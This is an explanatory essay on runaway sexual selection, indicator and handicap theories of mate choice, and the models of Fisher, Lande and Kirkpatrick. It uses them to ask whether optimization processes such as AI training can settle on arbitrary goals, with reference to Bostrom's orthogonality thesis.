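# Runaway sexual selection and whether optimization settles on arbitrary goals

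## The claim that evolved tastes show goals can be accidents

Sexual selection is the part of evolution that comes from differences in mating success. Animals compete with others of their own sex for mates, either by fighting them or by attracting partners, and the traits that help them win become more common in later generations. Biologists explain antlers, birdsong, bright plumage and courtship dances this way. In many species females do most of the choosing, and they often choose by an ornament, which is a trait, such as a long tail or a song, that influences mate choice but has no other obvious use.

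Biologists have disagreed since the 1870s about why animals prefer mates with showy traits. The question matters beyond biology because evolution is an optimizing process that tends to keep what works over the generations. If it can still leave animals with tastes that do nothing for them, then training an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which is also a form of optimization, might leave the system with goals that nobody intended and that serve no purpose.

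### Darwin, Wallace and the peacock

The peacock is the standard example. In April 1860, a few months after *On the Origin of Species* came out, Darwin complained in a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray that looking at a peacock's tail feather "makes me sick". His theory of natural selection explains features by how they help organisms survive and breed, but the peacock's long train looks like a hindrance.

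Darwin (1871) gave his answer a decade later in *The Descent of Man*, which distinguished success in coping with the conditions of life from success over rivals of the same sex in leaving offspring. An ornament can win mates while making its bearer's life harder. The male Argus pheasant has wing plumes so large that they keep him from flying. The plumes have shaded spots that look like balls in sockets, and he shows them off only when courting. Darwin thought that generations of hens had shaped the plumes by preferring the more ornamented males, much as farmers change a breed without meaning to by keeping the animals they like best.

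Darwin explained far less about why hens have the preferences they do. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, quote his remark that the pleasure animals take in certain colours "cannot, I presume, be explained", any more than the pleasure of certain flavours, though habit has something to do with it. His phrase for the capacity, a "taste for the beautiful", does not explain its origin.

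Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, at first agreed with Darwin about female choice but turned against the idea from about 1876. His mature objection, in *Darwinism* (1889), is a dilemma. Only a small share of young birds survive each year, and those are the healthiest and most capable. If the most ornamented males are not among them, those males die and the females' liking for ornament has no effect. If they are among them, survival already explains the ornament and the liking is superfluous. Wallace allowed that females might like ornament for its own sake but denied that this could make any difference, which is a little different from holding that every preference serves survival.

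Wallace attributed the train to surplus energy, since it grows from a small patch of skin near the powerful muscles that move the bird's legs and raise its tail. He reasoned that a species with enough energy for such growth must be thriving, and cited sportsmen in India who reported twelve hundred or more peafowl in an hour at a single spot. But *Darwinism* explains why related species grow different plumes only by the variability of individuals. So even in Wallace's account, vigour explains why a species has an ornament at all, while chance plays a large part in which ornament it has.

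Darwin's and Wallace's views were also closer than this makes them sound. Darwin had trouble explaining how attractive males leave more young in species where every male finds a mate. In *The Descent of Man*, he proposed that the most vigorous females breed first and prefer males who are vigorous as well as attractive, so his explanation implicitly included much of Wallace's emphasis on vigor.

### Fitness and inherited preferences

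The modern definition of fitness exposes a weakness in Wallace's dilemma. Fitness is the expected number of descendants left by a heritable variant, meaning any version of a trait that parents pass on through their genes. Survival counts only as a means to leaving descendants. Suppose a plain male lives for four breeding seasons and fathers three chicks in each, for a total of twelve, while a showy male lives for only two seasons but fathers eight in each, for a total of sixteen. If the hens' taste accounts for the difference between three chicks a season and eight, it is neither futile nor superfluous. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of a later theory of ornaments, notes that Darwin had seen the essential point: a male who fails at courtship does not die of it, but he mates late, or with a weaker female, or never.

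Hens' choices can shape plumes over many generations only if sons inherit plumes from their fathers. The hens' taste must also be heritable if it is to evolve. A mate preference in this sense is an inherited tendency to choose mates with more, or less, of some ornament. It need not involve conscious thought.

When both the ornament and the preference are heritable, they become correlated. Suppose half the birds in a species carry a gene for long tails, which affects only males, and half carry a gene for liking long tails, which affects only females. At the start, birds with one gene are no more likely than other birds to carry the other. For simplicity, each bird has one copy of each gene, which comes at random from its mother or its father. Hens with the preference mate only with long-tailed males, the other hens mate at random, and every hen raises the same number of young. In the next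 generation, 11 out of 16 birds with the preference gene also carry the long-tail gene, compared with 9 out of 16 birds without the preference gene.

That association is a genetic correlation, meaning that genes for a preference and genes for the preferred ornament tend to be inherited together. It gives a preference a second way to spread. Direct selection acts on a preference through the chooser's own survival and fertility, as when a hen picks a mate who brings her more food. Indirect selection acts through the genes that her offspring inherit along with the preference. A preference can therefore become common because the genes inherited with it are spreading, even if it does nothing for the hen who has it.

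### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Prum (2013), in *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, calls an attractive trait arbitrary when its appeal has no connection with any advantage that natural selection would favour in the chooser. In ordinary use, calling a preference arbitrary can also mean that it is useless, in that it brings the chooser no benefit; contingent, in that a slightly different history would have produced a different preference; or persistent, in that a population which has it tends to keep it. A preference can have one of these properties without the others, but people can shift from one meaning to another in an argument without anyone noticing.

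A taste counts as useless here if no benefit to the chooser determined which trait she prefers. A hen who follows the prevailing taste does benefit in one way, because she will tend to have sons whom the next generation of hens likes. But she would get that benefit from following any prevailing taste, so it cannot explain why hens prefer long tails to short ones. Measuring a benefit today also doesn't show that it produced the preference. Rodríguez's *Back to the Basics of Mate Choice* argues that elaborate ornaments take a lot of resources to grow and so come to reflect their bearers' condition even when females never chose for condition.

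Rodríguez considers a rule that produces a nearly useless preference with little contingency or persistence. Suppose a female simply mates with the nearest male. Males then compete to seem near, which favors loud calls and large bodies, though she gains nothing from choosing a loud male over a quiet one except perhaps a shorter search. This result is hardly contingent, since a louder call will seem closer in any species that judges distance by ear. The effect also does little to sustain itself. Where animals live so far apart that a female rarely meets two males at once, she has almost no choice to make.

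*Inferred Attractiveness* (DuVal, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2023) presents a computer model in which mate preferences are contingent, but they keep changing and can still be useful. Young females learn their preferences by watching older ones, instead of inheriting them. An observer who sees a female mate with a red, long-tailed male cannot tell which feature attracted her, so the observer comes to prefer whichever is rarer in the population. As that feature spreads, it stops standing out, and later observers prefer something else. The favoured feature therefore depends on what happens to be rare at the time, and it keeps switching as long as the males vary. When some variants survive much better than others, the females mostly end up preferring the variants that survive better.

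Persistence alone is the easiest case to explain. *The significant role of post-pairing male behavior* gives the example of males that prefer large females when larger females are more fertile. These males father more young if the gain in fertility outweighs the extra competition for large females. Any species with the same link is likely to evolve the same taste, which should last as long as the link does. Rodríguez says a similar case, in which females judge males purely by the quality of their nests, would need no special explanation.

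The kind of AI goal that worries people would be useless, contingent and persistent. Evidence that a goal has one of these properties is not by itself evidence that it has the other two.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Evolved tastes might support the thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that intelligence and final goals are independent of each other. Bostrom writes that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...". Intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. There are minor exceptions, since a very unintelligent system may have no room for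 complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A footnote limits this claim to what is "logically possible" and adds that giving a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) some particular goal might still be hard in practice. One possible mind is enough to show that a given level of intelligence can be combined with a given goal, however unlikely it is that anyone will ever build it. Likewise, a single brilliant mind whose goal was to count grains of sand would refute the view that great intelligence rules out pointless goals. Peahens add very little here, because nobody doubted that a creature of modest intelligence could have odd tastes.

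Empirical orthogonality is the stronger claim that realistic training and competition leave capable systems with arbitrary goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, a superintelligence would probably be moral by default, and empirical orthogonality would fail. Dung observes that Bostrom's thesis would still hold, because an immoral superintelligence would remain possible. The argument that AI endangers humanity would be much weaker.

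Dung also finds some support for orthogonality in current practice. Developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, even one as trivial as the points in a video game. Dung leaves open whether this holds for systems with very broad abilities. Even if it does, it shows that a system's goals can follow whatever developers reward, whereas an accidental goal would be one that the reward did not pick out. Bostrom suggests that people could predict a superintelligence's goal if its designers could engineer the goal they wanted, but this method would not work for accidental goals.

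Mate preferences can matter to empirical orthogonality because that thesis is about what optimizing processes tend to produce. Animal evolution is one such process, and it has been running for hundreds of millions of years, with results we can observe.

### From mate choice to AI

Reconstructed in steps, the inference runs as follows. To "fix" a preference is to spread it through a whole population.

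1. Selection has fixed some mate preferences that have no functional target: no benefit to the chooser determined what the preference was for.
2. Which preferences it fixed depended on history, that is, on where each population started and on chance events along the way.
3. Training an AI system resembles selection in the respects that produced those results.
4. So trained AI systems may acquire goals that are accidents of their training.

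The word "may" keeps the conclusion modest. Changing it to "usually" would require knowing how often mate preferences are useless and how much of their variety comes from history. The argument also leaves out persistence. A stray goal can do harm only if it lasts until somebody uses the system, and further training might remove it first, much as the females in DuVal and colleagues' model drop one fashion for another.

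The appeal to history at least rests on known mechanisms. Genetic drift, the random fluctuation of gene frequencies from one generation to the next, can change a small population a great deal. In a founder effect, a few individuals start a new population with an unrepresentative sample of the old one's genes. Davis and Arnocky list both among the chance events that could start the evolution of an ornament. Evolution is path dependent when its outcome depends on events like these.

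The argument depends most on the likeness between training and selection, which is open to serious objections. One point in its favour is that mate choice resembles some things outside biology. McCoy and Haig's *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* compares ornaments with school examinations. Quality is hard to measure directly, so choosers rely on a proxy, which often stops being a good measure once enough depends on it, as when teachers teach to the test. The paper is not about AI, but AI developers also train their systems on measurable proxies for what they want.

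The remaining claim is that some preferences have no functional target. Biologists disagree about this, and Rodríguez reports that decades of research have brought no consensus. DuVal and colleagues summarise three dominant accounts. On the runaway account, which goes back to the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, a preference becomes exaggerated through its genetic correlation with the ornament and brings no further benefit. On the indicator account, females favour ornaments that are reliable signs of something useful about the bearer, such as health or vigour. On the sensory bias account, the preference exists because evolution shaped the senses or the brain for some other task, such as finding food.

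More than one of these processes may be at work in the same species, so it matters which explanation bears the burden of proof. Prum treats the modern form of the runaway account as the null model, to be assumed until there is evidence for something more. Critics whom Davis and Arnocky cite reply that Fisher's process has causal requirements of its own, including a heritable preference and a genetic correlation, and that biologists should test for these as they would for any other hypothesis. If Prum is right about the null model, we should expect to find useless preferences. If most preferred traits turn out to be indicators, the inference to AI loses its first premise. Sensory bias would support the inference only in part, because the preference would have no purpose in mating but could be traced to another task where it did have one.

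## Fisher's view that preferences reinforce themselves

Darwin explained how a hen's taste could shape a cock's plumes, but not the taste itself. Ronald Fisher explained it in a short 1915 paper and more fully in a 1930 book. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit him with filling a major gap in Darwin's theory, because he proposed a genetic mechanism by which preferences could evolve even where males contribute nothing but sperm. Fisher treated tastes, like organs, as products of evolution that become common if the animals that have them leave more descendants. He concluded that a taste can keep spreading because it is already common.

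### From a small advantage to a runaway

The argument starts with an advantage unrelated to courtship. Suppose that cocks with slightly longer tails survive slightly better, for whatever reason. A hen who prefers longer tails will then tend to have hardier chicks than a hen who takes the first cock she meets, and her preference will spread with them. According to WordDisk's *Fisherian runaway*, the 1915 paper required only that the feature correlate with fitness, attract attention and vary enough for females to compare males; the females did not need to appreciate beauty.

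In 1930 Fisher described another way a mating preference could start. When a species is splitting into two forms suited to different regions, birds of each form keep turning up in the other's region. A hen who prefers the local colouring avoids fathers whose chicks would do badly there.

Once many hens prefer long tails, long-tailed cocks both survive better and attract more mates. Their mating advantage depends on how many hens are choosy and how strongly they choose. UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* gives a simple case in which half the females mate only with ornamented males and the rest pick either kind equally often. If the two kinds of male are equally common, the ornamented ones get 75% of the matings, so each gets 1.5 times as many as the average male. If only one female in ten were choosy, the ornamented males would get 55% of the matings, and each would get only 1.1 times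 the average.

A hen who chooses a long-tailed mate has long-tailed sons, and those sons attract other hens, so she has more grandchildren than a hen with no preference. Many of the grandchildren inherit her preference. As it becomes more common, long tails give the next generation of cocks a greater advantage in mating.

Longer tails at first help cocks survive, but past some length they become a hindrance. Fisher saw that the process would continue anyway as long as the extra matings outweighed the extra deaths, because hens who preferred long tails would still have more grandchildren through their long-tailed sons. He reasoned that tail length and the preference for it would increase together, each at a speed proportional to the development already reached. Both would therefore grow exponentially, which he called a runaway process.

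The runaway can stop if long tails kill so many cocks that the deaths cancel the gain in matings. It can also stop if so few cocks survive to the breeding season that even plain ones find mates, and attractiveness brings little advantage. Fisher expected the standstill to last far longer than the runaway, so that most species alive today would have finished their runaways, and the most extraordinary plumage would have come from sudden spurts of change. He admitted that the theory could not predict how any particular episode would end.

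Fisher also answered Wallace's objection, made about both butterflies and birds, that early deaths leave female choice with no effect. If the young of attractive and unattractive fathers die at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so choice among adults matters just as much when 99% of the young die as when none do.

On Fisher's account, a taste usually starts out useful and later becomes useless. History can affect which feature hens first prefer, since several features may be correlated with survival and hens may happen to notice one before the others.

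### Why choosing mates links the genes

Fisher's argument requires genes for the taste and genes for the ornament to be inherited together. As in the earlier two-gene example, choosy mating alone is enough to create this genetic correlation, because the chicks of a choosy hen and a long-tailed cock tend to get genes for the taste from her and genes for the tail from him.

No gene has to affect both traits, and the genes don't have to be on the same chromosome. When a bird makes eggs or sperm, genes on different chromosomes are separated half the time, so under random mating the association would halve in every generation. Choosy mating renews it in every generation, and the two effects tend towards a balance. Geneticists call this kind of association linkage disequilibrium, even when the genes aren't physically linked.

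Mead and Arnold, in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, describe how one could observe the link Fisher proposed between ornament and preference. Researchers would let a large number of males breed under the species' usual mating system, then plot the average ornament of each male's sons against the average preference of his daughters. If Fisher was right, the points will slope upwards, because males with showier sons will tend to have choosier daughters.

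### Lande's equations

Fisher's argument remained verbal for half a century, until Lande (1981) used equations for traits that depend on many genes to confirm that a runaway was possible. In his model, males mate with several females and provide only genes, and each female has many males to choose from. Every female finds a mate and raises the same number of young whatever her taste. Natural selection acts only on males, favouring an intermediate ornament.

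Let z be the average length of the males' tails and θ the length that is best for survival. Let y be the average preference, measured from the average male. A y of 1 means that hens most like a tail one unit longer than average, and a negative y means that they like shorter ones. If b is the strength of sexual selection and c the strength of natural selection, the net force on the ornament is

D = by − c(z − θ)

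The first term is the pull of the hens' preference, and the second is the pull back towards the best length for survival. Each generation,

change in z = G_mm · D

change in y = G_mf · D

Here G_mm is the genetic variance of the ornament, which measures how much males differ for inherited reasons. G_mf is the genetic covariance between the male ornament and the female preference. It measures the same association as the genetic correlation, but in the traits' own units. These equations omit constant factors, including a factor of one half that appears because selection acts on only one sex.

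The second equation expresses Fisher's idea. Hens with different preferences raise equally many young, so selection acts on the preference only indirectly, through the ornament.

Evolution comes to rest when D is zero. Setting by equal to c(z − θ) and rearranging gives

z = θ + (b/c)y

This is one equation with two unknowns, so its solutions form a line of equilibria instead of a single point. For any preference the hens have, there is a tail length at which the extra matings balance the extra deaths. Nothing in the equations makes one point on the line better than another.

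Whether a population reaches the line depends on how D itself changes. In one generation by grows by b·G_mf·D, and c(z − θ) grows by c·G_mm·D. So

change in D = (b·G_mf − c·G_mm) · D

If c·G_mm is larger than b·G_mf, D shrinks towards zero and the population settles on the line. If b·G_mf is larger, D grows by a constant percentage every generation, which is Fisher's runaway. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) gives Lande's line and his runaway condition in essentially this form.

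Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, describe the condition geometrically, using a graph with the ornament (tail length) on the horizontal axis and the preference on the vertical. The line of equilibria has slope c/b, and each population moves along a straight path with slope G_mf/G_mm. The population reaches the line if its path is less steep than the line. If the path is steeper, the population moves away from the line forever, because each increase in tail length strengthens the preference by more than the extra deaths can offset.

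### Two populations with opposite tastes

Suppose we measure tail length from the best length for survival, so θ = 0. Let b = 0.2, c = 0.1, G_mm = 1 and G_mf = 0.3. A population starts with tails at the optimum and hens who like them slightly longer, so z = 0 and y = 1. The force D is 0.2, so in the first generation tails lengthen by 0.2 and the preference rises by 0.06. D then falls by 4% a generation, because c·G_mm (0.1) exceeds b·G_mf (0.06) by 0.04. In total, z rises by 0.2/0.04 = 5, and y rises by 0.3 times as much, or 1.5. The population settles at y = 2.5 and z = 5.

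If G_mf is 0.7 instead, b·G_mf is 0.14 and D grows by 4% a generation, doubling about every 18 generations.

| Generation | y, with G_mf = 0.3 | z, with G_mf = 0.3 | y, with G_mf = 0.7 | z, with G_mf = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 4.35 | 22.4 | 30.5 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 4.92 | 174.3 | 247.5 |

A real tail could not follow the last column for long. The equations treat b, c and the genetic quantities as constants, and the only part of Fisher's two checks they include is a steady pull back towards θ.

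The stable case matters more for the question of accidental goals. Suppose a second population differs from the first only in that its hens start with a slight preference for short tails, so y = −1. With G_mf = 0.3, it comes to rest at y = −2.5 and z = −5. The two populations live in the same environment and obey the same equations, yet they end with opposite preferences and ornaments, even though neither has run away. Path dependence requires only that there be many possible resting points and that the starting point determine which one a population reaches.

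The process also widened the gap between the two populations' preferences from 2 units to 5. When tails start at the optimum, any initial preference grows to two and a half times its original size.

A preference can even appear where there was none, as a by-product of selection for survival. Suppose hens begin with no preference (y = 0) but tails are one unit too long for survival (z = 1). Natural selection shortens the tails, and because genes for liking long tails tend to accompany genes for having them, the preference falls below zero. Hens now favour shorter-than-average tails, which pushes tail length past the optimum. The population settles at y = −0.75 and z = −1.5, with tails 1.5 units too short for survival.

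Mead and Arnold suspect that stable outcomes of this kind are the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values than a runaway does. If they are right, the runaway, though spectacular, is the part of Fisher's theory that the argument about arbitrary preferences depends on least.

### Drift along the line

A population on the line isn't fixed there for good. How it responds to a disturbance depends on what has moved.

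Suppose a hard winter kills many of the longest-tailed cocks in the first population, and the average tail falls from 5 to 4. The preference also falls, from 2.5 to 2.2, because the dead cocks carried more than their share of the genes for it. The hens' remaining preference then makes tails longer again, and the preference rises with them. Both return to exactly their original values, so a single episode of selection on males has no lasting effect.

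Genetic drift can move the preference without moving the ornament. Suppose chance raises the average preference from 2.5 to 2.6 while tail length stays at 5. Tails are now a little too short for the hens' taste, so they lengthen, and the preference rises further with them. The population settles at a preference of y = 2.75 and a tail length of z = 5.5. The chance change of 0.1 in preference has grown to 0.25, and no force reverses it. Over many generations, the population wanders along the line.

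Mead and Arnold add that drift can separate populations quickly. Two populations that start from the same point may drift to opposite sides of the line, and selection then carries them in opposite directions. Turelli and colleagues, whom they cite, doubt that drift along the line is an efficient way to make populations unable to interbreed, which requires more than a difference in taste.

So these preferences persist in a limited sense. They recover when selection disturbs the males, but nothing stops chance changes from gradually accumulating. Some later models never reach a stable equilibrium. Mead and Arnold describe several in which selection acts on both ornament and preference, and the two cycle between long periods of exaggeration and long periods of decline.

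### Kirkpatrick's two genes

Mark Kirkpatrick also found a line of equilibria in a very different model, published in 1982, so the line is not just a product of Lande's simplifying assumptions about traits with many genes. *Effects of female preference intensity on the permissiveness of sexual trait polymorphisms* (Ponkshe and Endler, 2018) sets out and extends Kirkpatrick's model. The model has two genes, on different chromosomes or far enough apart to behave as if they were. One determines which of two ornaments a male has, and the other determines which preference a female has. Each animal carries a single copy of each gene.

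Suppose that long-tailed males are 20% less likely than short-tailed ones to survive to the breeding season. Hens with the preference gene are two and a half times as likely to accept a long-tailed male as a short-tailed one, and other hens mate at random. If p is the share of birds with the preference gene and t the share with the long-tail gene, survival and mating success balance whenever

t = 6p − 1

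For instance, when a quarter of the birds have the preference gene, the population can stay stable with half of them carrying the long-tail gene. Suppose there are 50 long-tailed and 50 short-tailed males, and 40 of the long-tailed and all of the short-tailed males survive. The three-quarters of hens that mate at random give the long-tailed males 40/90 of their matings, and the choosy quarter give them two-thirds. Long-tailed males therefore get exactly half of all matings, so the next generation has the same proportion of long-tailed birds as the last.

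When 20% have the preference gene, the population balances with 20% having long tails, and when 30% have the preference gene, it balances with 80% having long tails. If fewer than one-sixth have the preference gene, the long-tail gene dies out, and if more than one-third have it, the long-tail gene takes over. Again there is a line of balance points, and survival does not determine which one a population occupies.

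The line attracts nearby populations because rare males have an advantage. When long-tailed males are scarce, each gets a large share of the choosy hens, and that share shrinks as long-tailed males become more common. A runaway in Lande's sense cannot happen in this model or, as Mead and Arnold note, in any two-gene model. Tails come in only two lengths, so preference can at most make every male long-tailed.

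Ponkshe and Endler studied what happens away from the line. They simulated the model from every combination of starting frequencies, for up to 30,000 generations, and mapped the zone of combinations from which both kinds of male survived. The zone was broad when preferences were strong, and a random disturbance would seldom push a population out of it. Populations with weak preferences had a narrow zone and were therefore more likely to diverge by accident, one losing the first ornament and another losing the second.

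### Prum's null model

Richard Prum, the Yale ornithologist whose definition of arbitrary traits appeared earlier, treats these two models together as the Lande–Kirkpatrick null model of mate choice. Davis and Arnocky suggest that this null model could help make sense of mixed evidence about what attractive human traits indicate.

Prum's null model assumes as little as possible: heritable variation in an ornament and heritable variation in the preference for it. These are enough for ornaments and preferences to evolve together and for populations to diverge. The claim that a long tail also indicates health or good genes adds a third assumption, so Prum puts the burden of proof on that claim. According to Ponkshe and Endler, he would look for further selection on the ornament or the preference, because such selection alters the line of equilibria, and that change would give an ornament meaning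 or make it honest.

"Null" here means that no benefit leads hens to prefer one ornament over another. The model still includes plenty of selection, since hens' choices push males well away from the best design for survival.

Prum combines this with an aesthetic view that he traces to Darwin. Animals see, hear and evaluate their suitors, and ornaments evolve because the choosers find them attractive. Ornaments can evolve this way without carrying any information. The University of Michigan reports "Beauty happens" as his conclusion in a lecture defending the idea.

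One objection is that displays are often such a burden that they must bring some major benefit. Prum's side can reply that in Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models, preference and display reinforce each other until males carry serious burdens, as National Geographic explains. The male makes up for the burden by mating more, and the hen loses nothing by choosing him. The same article quotes a scientist who called it "methodologically wicked" to accept the runaway explanation without a great deal of proof.

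Part of Prum's case is hard to deny. Mead and Arnold argue that whenever females choose by a heritable ornament and differ genetically in their preferences, a genetic correlation will arise between preference and ornament, so Fisher's process will operate even if the ornament also indicates good genes. They think textbooks are wrong to present Fisher's process and good genes as rival explanations. But if Fisher's process accompanies every kind of mate choice, finding it in a species doesn't show that the ornament is meaningless, which is a reason not to read too much into the null model.

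A runaway wouldn't show that either. Moore and colleagues modelled males who judge rivals by the size of a signal, such as an earwig's forceps, and become less aggressive towards rivals with larger signals. Signal and body size could run away together under a condition closely parallel to Lande's, but only if the signal was honest, meaning that males with larger signals tended to have genes for larger bodies. Fisher had thought that ornaments for intimidating rivals could hardly become extravagant, because rivals would evolve to ignore anything except real prowess. In the model, the ornament becomes extravagant because it does go with real prowess.

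### Simulating Lande's model

Lande assumed an infinite population, constant genetic variation and hens who could survey every male. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, replaced these assumptions with a simulation of 10,000 individual animals. A hundred genes affected the ornament and a different hundred affected the preference. Each female could examine at most 5, 20 or 100 males before mating. Five is the most realistic limit, because females examined 4.5 males on average in the 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found data, and peahens examined three.

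Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations. Roff and Fairbairn put the current genetic values into Lande's condition to see whether it predicted a runaway, then compared the prediction with what happened. The results depended heavily on the kind of preference.

Some females had absolute preferences, each favouring an ornament of a particular size. Lande's condition never predicted a runaway for them, and none occurred. The algebra above shows why. If hens prefer a fixed tail length y, the pull of their preference is b(y − z), which weakens as tails approach that length. A runaway then requires b·G_mf to exceed (b + c)·G_mm. With the b, c and G_mm of the worked example, G_mf would have to be above 1.5, compared with 0.5 when preferences are relative.

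Other females had relative preferences, as in the worked example, and favoured males who exceeded or fell short of the average by some amount. When natural selection on the ornament was negligible, Lande's condition predicted a runaway every time, and one occurred every time. This fits the algebra, since almost any positive G_mf is enough when c is close to zero. But the result looked rather different from Fisher's description, because the ornament moved 167 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is a typical difference between individuals), while the preference moved only about three. If hens always prefer tails slightly longer than average, tails will keep growing even though the preference stays the same.

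Lande's condition predicted poorly when preference was relative and natural selection on males was strong. It predicted a runaway in only 16.7% of the combinations of settings, nearly all of them with very choosy females. When females could examine up to five males, no population ran away, even where the condition predicted it would. When they could examine 20 or 100, every population ran away, although the condition had predicted this for at most 15% of them. Ornaments in these populations moved so far from the survival optimum that fewer than 1% of males survived, and Roff and Fairbairn stopped the runs because extinction was inevitable. They allow that an infinite population might have reached an equilibrium eventually. They also think the extinctions probably reflect a flaw in the classic model, which assumes that females can search without penalty, when in nature the search would become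 harder as acceptable males grew scarce.

The genetic correlations were mostly small. Under absolute preferences, the great majority of settings gave values below 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. Values came close to 1 only when females were very choosy, they could examine 100 males, and preferences had much more genetic variation than ornaments. Roff and Fairbairn conclude that preference and ornament will usually evolve together very slowly, if at all. They expect the fastest change in species that form leks, gatherings where males display side by side and a female can compare many of them.

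These results weaken Fisher's claim that tastes strongly reinforce themselves, but they weaken the case for a line of equilibria less. If G_mf is zero in the worked example, preference and ornament have no genetic connection. The hens' taste then stays at its starting value, y = 1, and tails lengthen until they reach z = 2. A population that starts at y = −1 ends at z = −2. A genetic correlation makes the difference between the two populations larger but isn't needed to produce it. The difference arises because choosing doesn't lower a hen's fitness, so selection doesn't favor one taste over another. If choosing does lower fitness, the whole line can collapse to a single point.

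## The indicator view that preferences track a mate's quality

If being choosy reduces a hen's reproductive success, selection should remove any preference that brings her no compensating benefit, so many biologists have looked for one. On the indicator view, hens prefer long tails because long-tailed males tend to be healthier, to be better fathers or to carry better genes, and hens who choose at random therefore leave fewer descendants. The preference tracks male quality, and it should last as long as tail length remains a sign of that quality.

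### Benefits to the hen herself

A hen may benefit directly from her choice of mate. A healthy male can bring more food to the nest or defend a better territory, and she is less likely to catch parasites from him. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, think direct benefits are the easiest explanation for female preferences. They suspect theorists have neglected the subject because the mechanism looks too obvious to be interesting.

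It is less obvious why a hen who needs help should like an ornament that gets in the way. The male paradise flycatcher does much of the work of raising his young while carrying a tail up to two and a half times as long as his body. Price, Schluter and Heckman (1993), in *Sexual selection when the female directly benefits*, modelled a species in which hens can see a male's ornament but not his condition. Condition is not heritable in the model, so a hen cannot be choosing good genes for her chicks. Long tails make males worse fathers, but males in good condition make better fathers and also tend to have longer tails. Leaving out an adjustment for changes within each generation, evolution comes to rest when the average tail is

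z = θ_f + a·s·w²

Here θ_f is the tail length that would be best for raising young if condition didn't matter, a is the effect of a father's condition on the size of the brood, s is how much condition rises with each unit of tail, and w is how far a tail can depart from θ_f before it does the brood much harm. If a = 0.2, s = 0.5 and w = 3, tails end up 0.9 units longer than θ_f. If w = 10, because males do little to raise the young, they end up 10 units longer. If long tails do the brood no harm at all, the preference has no equilibrium and can keep growing.

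In this model, each hen does better by choosing a mate than by not choosing, but hens as a group can end up raising fewer young than before the preference evolved. Tails get longer while average condition, which isn't heritable, stays the same.

This preference is explained by its benefit to the chooser, but the model doesn't require the ornament to be a tail. A crest or a song would do as well if it went with good condition, and Price and colleagues found that selection often strengthens the link between condition and a trait that hens already favour. A preference can therefore track good condition even when chance determines which ornament is preferred.

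The benefit can also be smaller than it looks. Kuijper and colleagues point out that a good father whom many hens choose has to divide his care among many broods, so a hen may get more help from a plain male with no other mate.

### Why poor males don't fake it

Peacocks and many other showy males contribute little except sperm, so a female who gains from choosing among them probably gains good genes. But she can't see genes, and a long tail would attract as many females to a low-quality male as to a high-quality one. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that an ornament is reliable because it is a burden. In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage (2022) summarises this handicap hypothesis as the claim that signals reduce survival, a burden that high-quality individuals can bear more easily.

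Biologists were sceptical of the handicap principle at first. If a gene gives every male who has it the same long tail, a hen's sons inherit the burden along with any good genes, and she may gain nothing overall. Opinion changed after *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) analysed males whose signals depend on their quality. The important condition is that strengthening the signal slightly must harm a poor-quality male more than a good one. Grafen proved that, under fairly general conditions, a stable system of honest signals exists if the handicap principle's requirements hold, and that any stable signalling system meets those requirements.

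A simple example shows how the condition works. Suppose that a tail of length t multiplies a male's matings by e^(ht), where h is the strength of the hens' preference, and multiplies his chance of survival by e^(−t²/2q), where q is his quality. The logarithm of his overall success is then

ht − t²/(2q)

which is greatest when t = hq. If h = 0.5, a male of quality 1 does best with a tail of 0.5, and a male of quality 2 does best with a tail of 1.

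| Male | Tail | Survival, relative to no tail | Matings, relative to no tail | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, best tail | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| Quality 1, imitating quality 2 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Quality 2, best tail | 1.0 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 1.28 |

The poor male could grow the longer tail, but he would do no better than if he had no ornament at all.

The tail also stays informative as hens become more demanding. If h doubles, the best tail lengths double to 1 and 2, and the better male still has the longer tail. A tail whose length didn't depend on condition would stop being informative once every male had the gene for it, because hens would have no differences left to compare. This is the strongest reason to think that an exaggerated ornament can remain an indicator.

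In the example, the better male gives up more of his survival (22%) than the poorer one does (12%). But honesty depends on what a cheat would have to give up, not on what honest males give up. This has led to a long argument about whether "handicap" is the right word. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that trade-offs explain honest signals, rather than costs or handicaps. Biernaskie (2018) uses one general theory to explain both handicaps and effectively cost-free signals, with the difference depending on how the traits started out before they became signals. This argument matters less for whether preferences have targets, since the ornament is informative on either account.

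A male with good genes may die younger than his rivals because he puts more into display. Kuijper and colleagues therefore say that researchers looking for good genes should judge a female's choice by her offspring's expected contribution to later generations, not just by their survival.

### Parasites and the supply of good genes

If hens always mate with the males that have the best genes, those genes spread until nearly every male has them, and being choosy no longer gives a hen better chicks. Yet hens at leks keep choosing among males that offer them nothing but genes, which biologists call the lek paradox.

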